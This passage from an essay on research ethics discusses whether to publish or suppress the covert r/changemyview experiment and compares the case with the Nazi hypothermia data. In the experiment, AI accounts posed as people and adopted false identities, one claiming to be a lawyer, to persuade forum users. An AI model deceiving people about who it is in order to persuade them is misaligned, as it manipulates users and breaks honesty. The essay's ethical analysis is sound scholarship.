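Another argument for suppression is respect for the people used, because publishing a result turns their unwilling participation into someone else's achievement. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the Post that the experiment had left him feeling violated, though he also thought the researchers meant well. Someone who feels this way might reasonably object to being part of a celebrated finding, even anonymously.

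The main argument for publishing is that suppressing the result does not undo the harm to the targets, and means they went through it for nothing. Another team that doesn't know the answer may repeat the experiment on new people. These arguments are stronger when the result is reliable and hard to get any other way. The r/changemyview result has serious gaps, and researchers could have answered part of the question with volunteers.

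A tester can use the debriefing message to ask each target whether their data may appear in a paper, and leave out anyone who says no or doesn't answer. On r/changemyview, if a third of the people behind the 478 usable posts had agreed, each condition would have kept about 53 posts, fewer than the 62 needed to show that personalised comments beat the human baseline. Those who agreed might also have been the least annoyed or the least persuaded. Still, if most targets refuse, that is some evidence that the test wasn't acceptable.

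Another option is to publish the findings without giving the researchers academic credit. The moderators objected to researchers benefiting from a paper, but they did not try to hide the findings from their members. Their announcement linked to the draft results, and they left the AI comments up because members had "a right to know". A university could meet both concerns by publishing a plain report of the events and findings that nobody could list as an academic publication. If the report left out the researchers' names, a separate investigation would still have to hold them responsible.

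### Reusing the comments

The researchers promised never to use their dataset again, but this promise did not bind anyone else. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the released comments and posted their own version of the dataset online. They argue that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk, and say they studied public material without contacting anyone.

Their case is fairly strong because they studied what the AI wrote, not how people responded. Finding out that a chatbot pretended to be a lawyer doesn't require its target's permission. Their work also supports the critics by documenting how often the accounts adopted identities. It does little to weaken deterrence, since it gives the original researchers no new publication.

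They are less convincing when they say that the material contains no personally identifiable information about humans, their reason for considering the study exempt from ethics review. They labelled 46.1% of the comments as referring to the other person's identity. The label is loose, and in one of their examples it covers a remark about American tourists. But in another example the labelled words are "a centrist", and anyone who finds the original thread can see whom the account was talking to. Removing links to the threads and comments about individuals would have weakened the analysis only slightly.

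Research that reuses public posts can still cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its own researchers retracted after complaints, some from people with experience of its subject. The researchers had reported getting ethical approval. The lead researcher, Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, apologised for the distress to the community.

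### The comparison with medical experiments

Doctors have had this argument about much worse experiments. At the Dachau concentration camp, Nazi doctors held prisoners in icy water to study death from cold, and many died. In the 1980s Robert Pozos, who studied hypothermia at the University of Minnesota, wanted to use the results because no ethical experiment could cool people that far. Opponents thought that citing them would recognize the Nazi doctors as legitimate scientists. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency barred Nazi data on phosgene, a poison gas, from an agency report after the agency's own scientists protested.

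Henry Beecher, an American anaesthetist, argued for suppression in less extreme circumstances. In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), he described 22 studies that had endangered patients and argued that journals should not publish improperly obtained data, even if medicine lost something as a result. He compared this with American courts' refusal to admit evidence from illegal searches. The r/changemyview moderators made a similar argument.

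The comparison with Dachau fails in several ways. Posting false stories on a forum is wrong, but it is far less serious than torture and murder, and treating the two alike makes the lesser wrong harder to judge. Most of the Reddit users can be messaged and asked about the use of the data, which was impossible with the prisoners who died. Refusing to cite Nazi doctors would deter few people today, but a researcher considering another covert persuasion test may be watching what happens to this one. Knowledge of hypothermia is useful mainly to rescuers, while knowledge of persuasion also helps propagandists.

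People argued for years about whether it was right to use the results of the Dachau hypothermia experiments. In 1990 the surgeon Robert Berger examined the surviving evidence and concluded that the experiments were too badly conducted to rely on. An editor who receives a paper on a covert test should therefore have someone check the data before anyone debates whether their value outweighs the wrong done to the people tested.

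### What journals and conferences require

Medical journals have the clearest rule. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement on research ethics, journals should not accept reports of research that breaks its principles. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises editors in all fields, lists unethical research as a reason to retract a paper.

AI and security conferences rely more on disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has researchers fill in a checklist that covers risks to participants and ethics approval, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review. For its 2025 conference, USENIX Security required researchers to discuss the ethics of every paper and either share their code and data or explain why not. The option to explain matters for persuasion studies because a strict openness rule would force researchers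 to release prompts and tuned models that a careful tester would withhold.

These rules depend heavily on what researchers report about their own conduct. The r/changemyview researchers gave the moderators an approval number and could have put it on any checklist, but the checklist would not have shown that they had ignored the committee's advice. Many papers don't mention ethics review. In a 2021 study of research using Reddit data, cited by Retraction Watch, only 13.9% of the papers mentioned an ethics board or a similar term.

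In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit experiment unethical and want editors and peer reviewers to pay attention to the safety of communities. Before accepting a paper on a covert test, an editor could start by asking for the ethics committee's full decision, the moderators' written permission and the debriefing message, because it will be harder to refuse the paper after accepting it.

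### When a summary escapes peer review

A paper's claims can still be cited after the paper is withdrawn. Jaidka and Ahmed still cite the r/changemyview abstract, as an anonymous work that circulated through Retraction Watch. Its most quotable claim is that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. No reviewer ever asked about the discarded posts, and no journal can attach a correction to the claim.

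A published paper can be corrected. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Thomas Costello and his co-authors found a mismatch between their manuscript and their published analysis. They told the journal and supplied the raw data and updated results, which they say match the original findings in direction, significance and size. *Science* attached a notice to the paper while it evaluated the new analysis, so readers can see that there is a question about it.

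Suppression works only if the tester has kept the results private until the decision. A tester who may have to withdraw should not circulate a draft with headline numbers before an ethics complaint is settled, though the targets still need to hear promptly what happened to them. Once the numbers are out, withholding further information mostly keeps people from correcting the errors. In the r/changemyview case, the university could have given the data to a statistician with no connection to the researchers, removed the inferred traits, and published a short account of how many posts the accounts answered, how many the researchers discarded, and how the success rate changes when the discarded posts are included. The researchers would have gained no paper from it, and people who quote the abstract would have had a more reliable source.
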